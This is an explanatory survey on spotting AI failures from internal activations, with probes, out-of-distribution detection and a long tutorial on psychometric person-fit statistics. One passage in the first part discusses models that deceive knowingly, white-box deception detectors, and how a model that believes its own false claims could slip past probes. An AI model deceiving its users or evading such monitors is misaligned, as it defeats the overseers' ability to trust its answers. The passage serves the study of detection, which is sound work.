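# Detecting when an AI operates outside its competence from internal inconsistency

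## The question and the argument behind it

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Suppose one labels a picture "dog" with 99 percent confidence, but the numbers in its middle layers differ from those it usually produces for dogs. A user who sees only the label and the confidence has no reason to doubt the answer, though the middle layers might provide one. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) treated this mismatch as a sign that the picture shows none of the classes in the training data. Language models raise a similar problem, because their answers can be just as fluent when a question is beyond their competence. The question is whether a model's internal activity can reveal a failure that its answer does not show.

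### Activations, confidence and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers in between are the network's activations, also called its hidden state. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that computes about 59,000 activations at the last position of a question, before it produces any of the answer.

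The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the chosen class is the softmax confidence. Because exponentials grow fast, a modest lead in score produces near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3 percent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 percent when given random noise.

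Taken at face value, then, the number misleads, but it is still good at ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Low confidence separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.97 on the digits, 0.93 on pictures in ten classes and 0.87 on pictures in a hundred. Softmax confidence comes free with every answer, so a detector that reads activations has to offer something more. (The AUROC takes no account of how rare errors are, and even a high value can go with many false alarms.)

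The most common such detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher collects the activations behind many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the label. The probe's success may come only from information in the question. For example, if a question names a year after the model's training data ended, the answer is likely to be wrong whatever happens inside the model. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers given only the question. How much the activations add varies widely, even among small models. On Qwen3-1.7B, they improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise. On Llama 3.2 3B, they improved it by 21 to 25 points on two public question sets.

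### What counts as outside its competence

A model is outside its competence on a group of inputs when its error rate on that group is well above the rate its users accept. The digit classifier misread 1.69 percent of its test digits, but someone who accepts an error rate of 2 percent cannot say that it was outside its competence each time it misread one. It is outside its competence on random noise, because no answer to noise is right. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) instead defines competency for a single image, as the probability that the model's prediction is correct. This definition is convenient for scoring, but checking such a probability still takes many images, because any one prediction is either right or wrong.

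An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the model was trained on, but the model may still handle it well. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier on photographs, art and sketches and then gave it cartoons. They ranked the cartoons by how far the classifier's activations were from those for the training pictures. In the example they show, the classifier got all nine of the nearest cartoons right but only two of the nine farthest. Rejecting every cartoon as unfamiliar would have discarded many correct answers.

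A false answer also doesn't have to come from a lack of competence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intention that the listener accept it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a referee who makes a false but honest call because paranoia has led him to believe in a bribe. A model that deceives, by contrast, may be well within its competence, and may even need the true answer to avoid giving it. Telling deception from honest error is difficult in practice. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish and may not always be definitely true or false.

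### Three kinds of inconsistency

A model's answers to different questions can conflict. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways, for example by adding a double negation. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 86.6 percent. If every version had been as easy as the original and errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 95 percent, so the rewording must have caused some of the failures. A contradiction of this sort proves that at least one answer is wrong, even to someone who does not know the right one. Psychometricians also compare answers across questions, using person-fit statistics to look for improbable patterns of right and wrong answers in a test taker's results.

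Repeated answers to one question can conflict too. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran each of 270 prompts ten times. Claude 4.7 was largely consistent on 92.2 percent of them, but one of its answers was that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and another was that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but some errors are the same every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen extra answers to each question and separated out the errors the model made every time. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings of repeated answers spread, detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. It scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant errors, almost by definition, because it relies on answers that differ. Probes on the model's hidden state reached 0.75 to 0.86 on the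 constant errors, or 0.69 to 0.79 when the researchers trained them on a different set of questions. Larger models in the study made fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones.

That result is one reason to look inside the model. Internal inconsistency, as in the dog example, is a mismatch between a model's activations and its output, judged against the activations that normally accompany that output. Checking for it requires only one question and one answer. The check must include the output, because activations typical of a cat are ordinary on their own and inconsistent only when the model's label is "dog".

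### The argument in four premises

The case for using such mismatches as a warning rests on four claims:

1. Sound answers of one kind come with similar activations.
2. Failures come with activations that are unusual for the answer given.
3. A detector can measure the departure, and the measurement adds to what the model's confidence already shows.
4. The same holds when a false answer is deliberate.

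*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) is a recent attempt to apply the argument. A network trained on clear daytime scenes may misclassify a foggy one with softmax confidence as high as usual, so the method searches the activations of several layers for signs of failure that don't appear in the output layer.

A detector can be useful even if the claims have exceptions, but the exceptions determine what it misses and what it flags by mistake. Activations can be typical or unusual for the answer given, and the answer can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of three from language models, and the cartoons of Müller and colleagues provide the fourth.

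The last column of the table gives a sense of proportion, using results from *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025). They scored how closely the activations of an image classifier, VGG16, matched the pattern typical of the class it chose. The classifier was right on 77 percent of its test pictures. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the right answers also accepted 63 percent of the wrong ones. The counts in the column are calculated from these three percentages.

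| Activations for the answer given | Answer | Example | Pictures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Right | A language model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Honolulu | 731 |
| Unusual | Wrong | A language model with no information about one Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland | 85 |
| Typical | Wrong | A language model gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago | 145 |
| Unusual | Right | A classifier correctly labels two of the nine cartoons farthest from its training pictures | 39 |

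More errors looked typical than stood out. A language model can make such an error when it gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago occur together so often in the training text that the model can produce the city from the association alone. Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how far the model's prediction shifted. They classed an error as a consistent misconception if the prediction shifted more than it did, on average, for correct answers. The model produces these misconceptions by much the same process of recall as it produces facts. Probes on LLaMA-3-8B distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for fabrications like the Portland one. The probes were trained on labelled errors, and a detector built from sound answers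 alone has less information. Misconceptions made up 14 percent of answers about the most popular subjects, which people are most likely to ask about, and 1 percent of answers about the least popular.

Unfamiliar input can also look typical. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because the network had never been trained to tell the two apart. A standard measure of distance from the training pictures detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

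A correct answer reached by a rare route causes the opposite problem, a false alarm. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how most training pictures produce activations near a common center, while some produce activations far from it, close to those of unfamiliar pictures. The first premise holds even less well for language models. In the late layers of LLaMA-3-8B, Cheang and colleagues found that the activations behind different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. Fabrications resembled one another more, at about 0.5. They were also the most common result, making up 60 percent of all answers on this deliberately broad set of factual prompts. A detector that used all of the model's answers to define what is normal would have treated fabrication as normal. A detector needs a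 trusted reference set, meaning cases that someone has good reason to believe are sound, and a narrower definition of what makes two answers the same kind. Language models lack the predefined classes that provide this definition for a classifier.

Even a real departure may add little to what a user can already learn from the model's confidence. On ordinary errors, the activation score of Capelli and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.83 on VGG16 and 0.87 on a newer classifier, while plain softmax confidence had 0.87 and 0.90. Activations can still be useful if they do worse than confidence, since a detector can combine the two. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested how much activations add to a detector that already uses everything available outside them, including the prompt, the text of the answer, its probabilities and the agreement among repeated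 answers. Adding the hidden state raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The identifier task left little room for improvement, because on one model the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

In other tests, too, the size of the gain from internal features depends on the comparison. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), these features improved the ranking of an object detector's errors in 15 of 16 conditions, but they made the estimated error probabilities more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, in only 4. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares answers at an early stage of the model's reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, hidden states added little across questions, but they still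 helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Evidence about honest errors cannot settle whether deliberate ones can be detected, because a model can lie without any gap in its knowledge. Earlier work reviewed in *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some hope. It found that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one, a mismatch that a detector could look for. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) considers methods that read internal representations more promising than monitoring a model's behavior from outside. But Haralambiev (2026) warns that a model may come to believe the false things it says. Its activations and output would then agree, and its false answers would be as hard for a probe to detect as an honest error, such as the belief that Obama was born in Chicago.

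## How person-fit statistics are computed

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have worried for almost a century about ordinary-looking scores that come from strange answers. In 1929, Thurstone and Chave wanted a rule for removing careless or confused respondents from their data, according to *Diagnosing Person Misfit* (Rudner and Wright, 1995).

Mousavi, Tendeiro and Younesi (2016), in *Person fit assessment using the PerFit package in R*, give an invented example in which two people each get five questions right on a ten-question test. One answers the five easiest correctly, the other the five hardest. Middling ability explains the first result well but not the second, because anyone who can solve the hard questions should be able to solve the easy ones. Perhaps the second person had seen the hard questions in advance, or skipped the first page. The second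 person's score is therefore a much weaker guide to ability than the first person's. A person-fit statistic measures how far each pattern of answers departs from the pattern expected at that score or ability.

### The Rasch model

Item response theory (IRT) supplies the expected pattern. It gives the probability that a person answers a question, or item, correctly, from the person's ability and the item's properties. The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, places people and items on one scale. For a person of ability θ and an item of difficulty b, the probability of a right answer is

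P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance, and a person one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. The units are logits, because θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Richer models include more properties of the item. The three-parameter model adds how sharply an item separates strong from weak test takers and how easy it is to guess.

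The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the probabilities of answering each item correctly add up to the person's score. The estimate doesn't depend on which items the person got right, so the two people in the example would receive the same one. Mousavi and colleagues used the three-parameter model, in which the estimate does depend on which items were right. The first person's estimate was 0.26, close to the true ability of 0. The second person's likelihood was nearly flat at its peak, meaning that a range of abilities fit the answers about equally well.

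Suppose a small test has six Rasch items with difficulties −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A person of ability 0 has a 92, 82, 62, 38, 18 and 8 percent chance of getting them right. These chances add up to an expected score of 3, so anyone who gets three items right has an estimated ability of exactly 0. Three of the patterns that give this score are 111000, 101010 and 000111, where the items run from easiest to hardest and 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

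### Counting answers out of order

The oldest approach uses only the order of the items by difficulty. In Louis Guttman's ideal scale, a person who gets an item right also gets every easier item right, as in 111000, where items run from easiest to hardest and 1 marks a right answer. A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the person gets the harder one right and the easier one wrong. The pattern 101010 has three errors, because the third item is right although the second is wrong, and the fifth is right although the second and fourth are wrong. The pattern 000111 has 3 × 3 = 9 errors, because each of the three items answered correctly is harder than each of the three answered incorrectly.

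The largest possible count depends on the score, so psychometricians divide by it. For r right answers out of k items,

U1 = errors / (r(k − r))

U1 is 0 for 111000, 0.33 for 101010 and 1 for 000111. It is undefined for a score of zero or a perfect score, since neither can contain a Guttman error.

A count of this kind doesn't account for how far apart the items are in difficulty. Under the Rasch model, if a person gets exactly one of two items right, the odds that it is the easier one are e raised to the gap in difficulty. For the easiest and hardest of the six items, the gap is 5 and the odds are 148 to 1. For two items 0.1 apart, the odds are 1.1 to 1, so a Guttman error between them is nearly as likely as the expected order and gives almost no information about the person. Rudner and Wright criticize the caution index, which Takahiro Sato devised in 1975 to measure departures from Guttman's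 order, for the same reason. Items of equal difficulty raise the index even though they have no order.

Later statistics take the spacing into account by using the share of the whole group that got each item right. The modified caution index adds up these shares over the items that one person got right. It then rescales the sum to run from 0, the largest sum possible, when those were the easiest items, to 1, the smallest, when they were the hardest. U3 is computed the same way but uses the logarithm of each share's odds, which gives more weight to differences among very easy or very hard items. If the group's shares equal the six probabilities above, 101010 has a modified caution index of 0.37 and a U3 of 0.33. U3 equals U1 here because the log odds are evenly spaced.

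H^T compares the person directly with every other test taker. It adds up the covariances between the person's response pattern and each of the others, then divides by the largest sum possible given everyone's total scores. A high value means the person found the same items hard as everyone else. Low and negative values indicate misfit.

None of these statistics has a natural cutoff. The software that Mousavi and colleagues describe sets one by generating many answer patterns that fit and taking the value that only 5 percent of them fall beyond. With such a cutoff, H^T flagged 52 of 806 people who answered 28 items, or 6.45 percent, not much more than the 5 percent expected by chance.

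### The likelihood of a pattern

With an IRT model, the probability of the whole pattern can serve as the measure of fit. The most widely used statistic of this type is lz, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. Its starting point is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the pattern's probability. IRT assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another once ability is fixed, so the probabilities of the separate answers multiply and their logarithms add. Write X for the answer to an item (1 or 0) and Q for 1 − P. Then

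l = Σ [X log P + (1 − X) log Q]

where Σ means the sum over all items. The pattern 111000 has a log-likelihood of −1.51, which is a probability of 22 percent. For 101010 it is −4.51, or 1.1 percent, and for 000111 it is −10.51, or about 1 in 37,000. (Each Guttman error lowers the log-likelihood by exactly 1, because neighboring items are one logit apart.)

A log-likelihood is hard to interpret on its own. It is lower for longer tests, because more probabilities are multiplied, and for tests whose items have a difficulty close to the person's ability. Subtracting the average log-likelihood for a person of this ability and dividing by the standard deviation corrects for both effects.

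For the easiest item, a right answer contributes −0.079 and a wrong one −2.579. The first happens 92.4 percent of the time, so the average contribution is −0.269. The two values are 2.5 apart, and the variance of a quantity with two possible values is PQ times the square of the distance between them, here 0.070 × 6.25 = 0.438. The other items work the same way:

| Difficulty | P | If right | If wrong | Average | Variance |
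|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0.924 | −0.079 | −2.579 | −0.269 | 0.438 |
| −1.5 | 0.818 | −0.201 | −1.701 | −0.475 | 0.336 |
| −0.5 | 0.622 | −0.474 | −0.974 | −0.663 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.663 | 0.059 |
| 1.5 | 0.182 | −1.701 | −0.201 | −0.475 | 0.336 |
| 2.5 | 0.076 | −2.579 | −0.079 | −0.269 | 0.438 |

The averages add up to −2.813 and the variances to 1.665, which makes the standard deviation 1.290. So for 101010,

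lz = (−4.509 + 2.813) / 1.290 = −1.31

The same calculation gives +1.01 for 111000 and −5.96 for 000111. Large negative values indicate misfit.

The variances can be added only if the answers are independent given ability. Answers to several questions about one reading passage usually are not, because a reader who misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. *Asymptotically Correct Person Fit Z-Statistics for the Rasch Testlet Model* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adapts lz to tests with such groups of questions.

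### One formula with different weights

The numerator of lz has a simpler form. Subtracting the average from the log-likelihood cancels every term that doesn't depend on the answers, and what remains is a case of

W = Σ (X − P) w

where w is a weight for each item. X − P is the surprise in each answer: small and positive for a right answer to an easy item, close to −1 for a wrong one. For lz the weight is log(P/Q), which in the Rasch model is just θ − b. In 101010 the four answers that went as expected contribute about +0.19 each and the two surprises, on the second and fifth items, −1.23 each. The total is −1.70, the same difference as before. Nothing in the formula is peculiar to exams. It would work for any set of yes-or-no events with known probabilities, though a network's activations are not events of that kind.

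Infit and outfit are the two person-fit statistics most closely associated with the Rasch model. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) defines both from the squared surprise, (X − P)², where X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the model's probability of a correct answer. The average squared surprise for an item is PQ, where Q is 1 − P. Outfit divides each squared surprise by that item's PQ, then averages the results over the items. Infit divides the sum of the squared surprises by the sum of the PQs. Both should be near 1 for a person who follows the model, and misfit raises both.

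Squares seem to have no place in a formula for W, which is linear in X. But X can only be 0 or 1, and for those two values

(X − P)² = PQ + (X − P)(1 − 2P)

so the squared surprise is a constant plus a weighted ordinary surprise. Apart from constants, then, infit is W with the weight 1 − 2P, and outfit is W with the weight (1 − 2P)/PQ. These weights have the opposite sign to that of lz, which is why misfit makes lz fall but infit and outfit rise.

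| Statistic | Weight w | Easiest item (P = 0.92) | Third item (P = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lz | log(P/Q) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Infit | 1 − 2P | −0.85 | −0.24 |
| Outfit | (1 − 2P)/PQ | −12.1 | −1.04 |

Outfit gives the easiest item nearly twelve times the weight of the third, while lz gives it five times the weight and infit about three and a half times. A single slip on a very easy item therefore dominates outfit but may barely affect infit. Linacre and Wright show this with a 16-item test. A person who misses the easiest item, gets the next eight right and misses the rest has an outfit of 3.8 but an infit of 1.0. A person who gets only items 1 to 4 and 9 to 12 right, as someone with special knowledge of one topic might, has an unremarkable outfit of 0.9 and a somewhat raised infit of 1.3.

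On the six-item test the statistics agree about the order of the three patterns:

| Pattern | Guttman errors | U1 | lz | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 0 | 0 | +1.01 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 101010 | 3 | 0.33 | −1.31 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| 000111 | 9 | 1 | −5.96 | 4.20 | 6.10 |

The best weights depend on the kind of misfit one is looking for, and partly on taste. Linacre, in *Lz*, tried lz on a set of typical patterns, found that it flagged only one that the other two statistics missed, and judged it "markedly less useful". Critics object that infit and outfit don't rank patterns by probability. *Person Fit Statistics* accepts this but questions its relevance, because an improbable pattern doesn't necessarily give a misleading score. On this view, a fit statistic should measure how much the misfit disturbs the estimate of ability.

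### Why six items are too few

Users of lz usually compare it with the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A cutoff of −1.645 should then flag 5 percent of the people who follow the model, and −2.33 should flag 1 percent. This comparison relies on a sum of many independent surprises being approximately normal, but the sum here has only six terms. On this test lz can never exceed +1.01, whereas a standard normal variable does so 16 percent of the time.

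The Rasch model lets us check the normal approximation exactly, because once the score is fixed, the probability of each pattern no longer depends on ability. Of the twenty patterns with three right answers, 111000 accounts for 53 percent of the probability. Patterns with three or more Guttman errors account for 12.5 percent, so about one person in eight with a score of 3 has a pattern at least as irregular as 101010 even when nothing is wrong. The normal approximation gives 9.4 percent. The gap is far wider for 000111, which has an lz of −5.96. Its exact probability given the score is about 1 in 15,000, while the normal approximation gives 1 in 800 million. Either figure is reason enough to look into that person's test.

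The error comes mainly from skew. A person who follows the model gives mostly unsurprising answers and occasionally a very surprising one, so lz has a long negative tail. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, give a formula for the skewness, which is −1.17 for the six items at ability 0, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. In their simulations, the distribution of lz was visibly skewed with 12 items and almost normal with 500, as long as lz was calculated from the person's true ability.

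### Estimating ability from the same answers

In practice the true ability is unknown, so the same answers must be used both to estimate it and to test the fit, which makes the pattern look more regular than it is. If someone is lucky and gets more items right than their ability warrants, their estimated ability rises. The predicted probabilities of right answers rise with it, so the extra right answers look less surprising. In the Rasch model, the estimate makes the differences between the actual answers and their predicted probabilities add up to exactly zero. As a result, lz varies less from person to person than it would under a standard normal distribution, even on a very long test, and the usual cutoffs flag too few people.

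In 2001, Tom Snijders published a correction to lz. He adjusted each item's weight so that small errors in the estimated ability no longer affect the result, and calculated the variance from the adjusted weights. Psychometricians call the corrected statistic lz*. The October 2026 version of *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026), which corrects an error in the published article, reaches the same result by a shorter argument in three steps.

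First, the estimate of ability is off by roughly the surplus of right answers divided by the test information I, a measure of how precisely the test determines ability. In the Rasch model the surplus is the score minus the score expected at the true ability, and I is the sum of the PQs. (Other models weight the surprises before adding them up.) Second, an error in ability changes every P and so changes W, by about −Σ P′w for each logit, where P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability. Third, combining the two gives W at the estimated ability as a new weighted sum of the same surprises, with the variance

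Var(W) ≈ Σ w²PQ − (Σ P′w)² / I

The first term is the variance that lz uses. The second is a square divided by a positive number, so the correction can lower the variance but never raise it. Lin and colleagues had derived much the same formula for lz*.

For the patterns with a score of 3, the correction is zero because P′ equals PQ in the Rasch model and, at ability 0, the positive weights of the three easy items exactly cancel the negative weights of the three hard ones. For a score of 5 on the same test, the estimated ability rises to 2.44 and all the weights are positive except the last, which is close to zero, so the weights no longer cancel. The correction subtracts 0.64 from the uncorrected variance of 1.47, leaving 0.83. Sinharay uses the formula to explain why the reduction in Snijders's simulations grew as ability moved from 0 to 2.

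A person who misses only the third-easiest item has the response pattern 110111. The uncorrected lz for this pattern is −1.82, which is low enough to be flagged at the 5 percent cutoff but not at the 1 percent cutoff. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives an lz* of −2.42, which is flagged at both. Under the normal curve, 0.8 percent of people would have an lz* this low or lower. The exact figure is higher: among people with one wrong answer, 4.7 percent miss this item or an easier one. The uncorrected lz gives a closer estimate of 3.4 percent.

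The corrected variance matches the exact variance among people with a score of 5, which is also 0.83. The uncorrected lz uses too large a variance, which makes it miss people, and doesn't adjust for skew, which makes it flag too many. These errors partly offset each other, so correcting only the variance leaves the excess flags caused by skew. Gorney and colleagues describe this trade-off for tests of ordinary length and propose three versions of lz* that also adjust for skew. In their simulations, with 12, 36 and 72 items, these versions kept false alarms under control.

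Sinharay measured how much of the problem remains on realistic tests by simulating, for each test length, a million people whose answers fit the model. When ability was estimated by maximum likelihood and the cutoff was meant to flag 1 percent of these people, lz* flagged 1.7 percent on 12 items, 1.5 percent on 36 and 1.3 percent on 72. With a cutoff meant to flag 5 percent, it flagged 5.8, 5.2 and 5.0 percent.

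He also found an avoidable source of false alarms in a widely used program. For some other ways of estimating ability, the program shifts the mean of the statistic by an amount given in Snijders's paper, but the derivation shows that this shift is unnecessary. With one of these estimates and 12 items, the false-alarm rate at the 1 percent level was 1.6 percent with the shift and 1.2 percent without it. Even this small difference matters in cheating investigations, where a false alarm means accusing an honest person.

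### Patterns that are too orderly

A response pattern can also contain too few surprises, which psychometricians call overfit. The Rasch model predicts some disorder, because a person's answers to items near their ability are close to coin tosses. In Linacre and Wright's 16-item test, neighboring items are about 0.4 logits apart, so a person who gets half the items right has chances of about 55 and 45 percent of answering the middle two correctly. In a perfect Guttman pattern, that person gets the eight easiest items right and the eight hardest wrong. This pattern has an outfit of 0.3 and an infit of 0.5, both well below 1.

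Linacre and Wright object even to a perfectly ordered response pattern, called a Guttman pattern, because a measurement should not depend on which items the test includes. Splitting the pattern where the answers change from right to wrong gives an easy test with every answer right and a hard test with every answer wrong. The ability estimate is plus infinity on the easy test and minus infinity on the hard one, so the only information about ability is the position of the change, which something other than ability may have caused.

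Rudner and Wright suggest two such causes. A slow, careful worker may get every item right until time runs out and then miss the rest, which looks like a sharp limit of ability if the hard items come last. A class may also have learned all the material covered in the first half of a test and none of the material in the second.

*What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* (Linacre, 2002) gives rough ranges for both statistics. Values from 0.5 to 1.5 are good for measurement, values above 2 distort it, and values below 0.5 do no damage but can make a test seem more reliable than it is. The pattern 111000 has an infit of 0.40, so it counts as overfit by these ranges, even though more than half of the people who get three items right produce it. Ranges like these make sense only on a test long enough for perfect order to be improbable.

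On a longer test, overfit shows up in lz as a large positive value, but researchers who use lz to look for cheating or carelessness normally set a cutoff only on the negative side. Linacre and Wright also address high values of infit and outfit before low ones, because high values can change what a score means, while low values only make it less precise than it appears. This order also helps because the average of each statistic is usually forced to be near 1, so a few very erratic test takers make everyone else look too orderly. Most of the apparent overfit disappears once an analyst removes the erratic test takers.

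## What a person-fit flag shows about a human test taker

Nobody knows for certain who cheated or guessed on a real test, so researchers measure detection mostly by simulation. They generate answer patterns that follow the model, alter some of them, and count how many of the altered patterns a statistic flags.

How far to trust a flag depends on this detection rate and on how common altered patterns are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test takers have altered patterns, and a statistic flags 20 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. It correctly flags 10 people and wrongly flags about 48, so only about one flag in six is correct. Even if it caught 95 percent of the altered patterns and still flagged 5 percent of everyone else, about half of its flags would be wrong.

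### Which statistic detects most

In 2003 George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics on simulated data. H^T, which compares a person's answers with everyone else's and needs no IRT model, performed best overall. It was also among the best for each of five kinds of aberrant answering and at each of three test lengths, according to *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic* (Linacre, 2012). Karabatsos recommended treating values below 0.22 as misfit. Linacre found that H^T had a correlation of about −0.9 with infit, but he could not find an infit value that corresponded to 0.22. He suggested that each data set may need its own simulation to set the cutoff.

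*Adjusted Rasch person-fit statistics* compares H^T with four statistics based on the Rasch model. H^T detected substantially more of the aberrant patterns than the other four on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10. Aberrant patterns are hard for any statistic to detect on a short test, because there are few answers to use and a few surprising ones are common even among people who follow the model.

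*Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?* (Sinharay, 2017) repeated Karabatsos's simulations. The code for the repeat, Educational Testing Service's *Person_fit_analysis* (2017), computes an AUROC for each of 60 simulated cases and combines them with the DerSimonian-Laird method, a standard way to average results from separate studies. Its documentation describes Karabatsos's way of computing the overall AUROC as inappropriate. H^T's first place is therefore less secure than the 2003 comparison suggests, and a statistic that performs best in simulations may not do so on real answers.

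### When more cheating is harder to detect

Differences between tests can matter more than differences between statistics. *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* (Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues, 2007) simulated a 121-item test and imitated cheating by marking 18, 24 or 36 randomly chosen items right. Some of those answers were already right, so marking 18 items changed about 13 answers for the weakest people and 7 for people of average ability. The cutoff for lz flagged 5 percent of unaltered response patterns.

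The table gives the percentage of altered patterns that lz flagged when the researchers computed it from each person's true ability. Item difficulties ran from −2.7 to 2.7 on the full-range test and from −2.7 to −1 on the easy one.

| Ability | Full range, 18 items | Full range, 36 items | Easy, 18 items | Easy, 36 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 45.3 | 92.5 |
| −2.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
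| −1.0 | 52.4 | 95.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.0 | 20.6 | 52.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

On the full-range test, cheating is easiest to detect in weak test takers, because more of their answers change and the new ones are more surprising. On the easy test, at ability −1, lz flagged cheaters less often than honest test takers, and even less often when they cheated more. Test takers at this level would probably have got most of these items right anyway, so each extra right answer makes the pattern more probable than usual. This is called overfit, and a cutoff on the negative side cannot detect it. On an even easier test, with 36 items altered for people of ability −2, the usual cutoff caught practically nobody, while a cutoff on the positive side caught 64 percent.

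Cheating is also harder to detect when answers are easier to guess, because a right answer to a hard question is then weaker evidence of cheating. At ability −1 on the full-range test with 18 items altered, lz detected 87 percent of the patterns when someone with no knowledge had about a 10 percent chance of guessing an item correctly, but only 34 percent when the chance was about 25 percent, as on a four-option test.

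These rates assume that the tester knows each person's true ability. In practice the tester has only an estimate from the same answers, and cheating raises it. Using the estimate lowered detection from 77 to 48 percent for the weakest people on a test with difficulties from −2.7 to 0. Armstrong and colleagues attribute most of the lost power to the inflated estimates. The lz* statistic corrects the distribution of lz for honest test takers, but it doesn't correct this inflation. Using the estimate can also raise detection. At ability 0 on the full-range test, detection rose from 21 to 28 percent, because wrong answers to easy items look odder in someone whose estimated ability is too high.

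One remedy is to remove suspicious answers before estimating ability. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* develops a related approach that improves the ability estimate over repeated rounds.

### The people who define what is normal

A person-fit statistic also depends on a model of how people normally answer. If that model is wrong, honest answers can look aberrant. On a four-option item of difficulty 2.5, the Rasch model, which leaves out guessing, gives a person of ability −2.5 about 1 chance in 150 of a right answer. If that person guesses when stuck, the real chance is slightly better than 1 in 4. For a person of ability 2.5, the two chances are much closer, at 50 and 63 percent. An analyst who uses the Rasch model here will tend to flag the weakest test takers for ordinary lucky guesses.

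*Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found in simulations that, with a wrong IRT model, the false-alarm rate at a particular ability could be far too high even when the rate for the whole group was about right. A tester who checks only the overall rate will miss this. People of very high or very low ability were the most likely to be affected.

The item difficulties in the model come from real answers, usually including those of the people the tester hopes to catch. Suppose 92 percent of careful test takers get an easy item right, but 30 percent of the whole group guess at random among four options. Then only 72 percent of the group get it right. The error rate for the item is therefore 28 percent instead of the 8 percent found among careful test takers, which makes a guesser's wrong answer look more ordinary than it should.

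*A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which the detection rate of the person-fit statistic lz\* fell from 96 to 76 percent as the share of test takers who made no real effort rose from 10 to 30 percent. Over the same range, the largest error in the estimates of how sharply items separate strong from weak test takers grew from 1.5 to 2.5.

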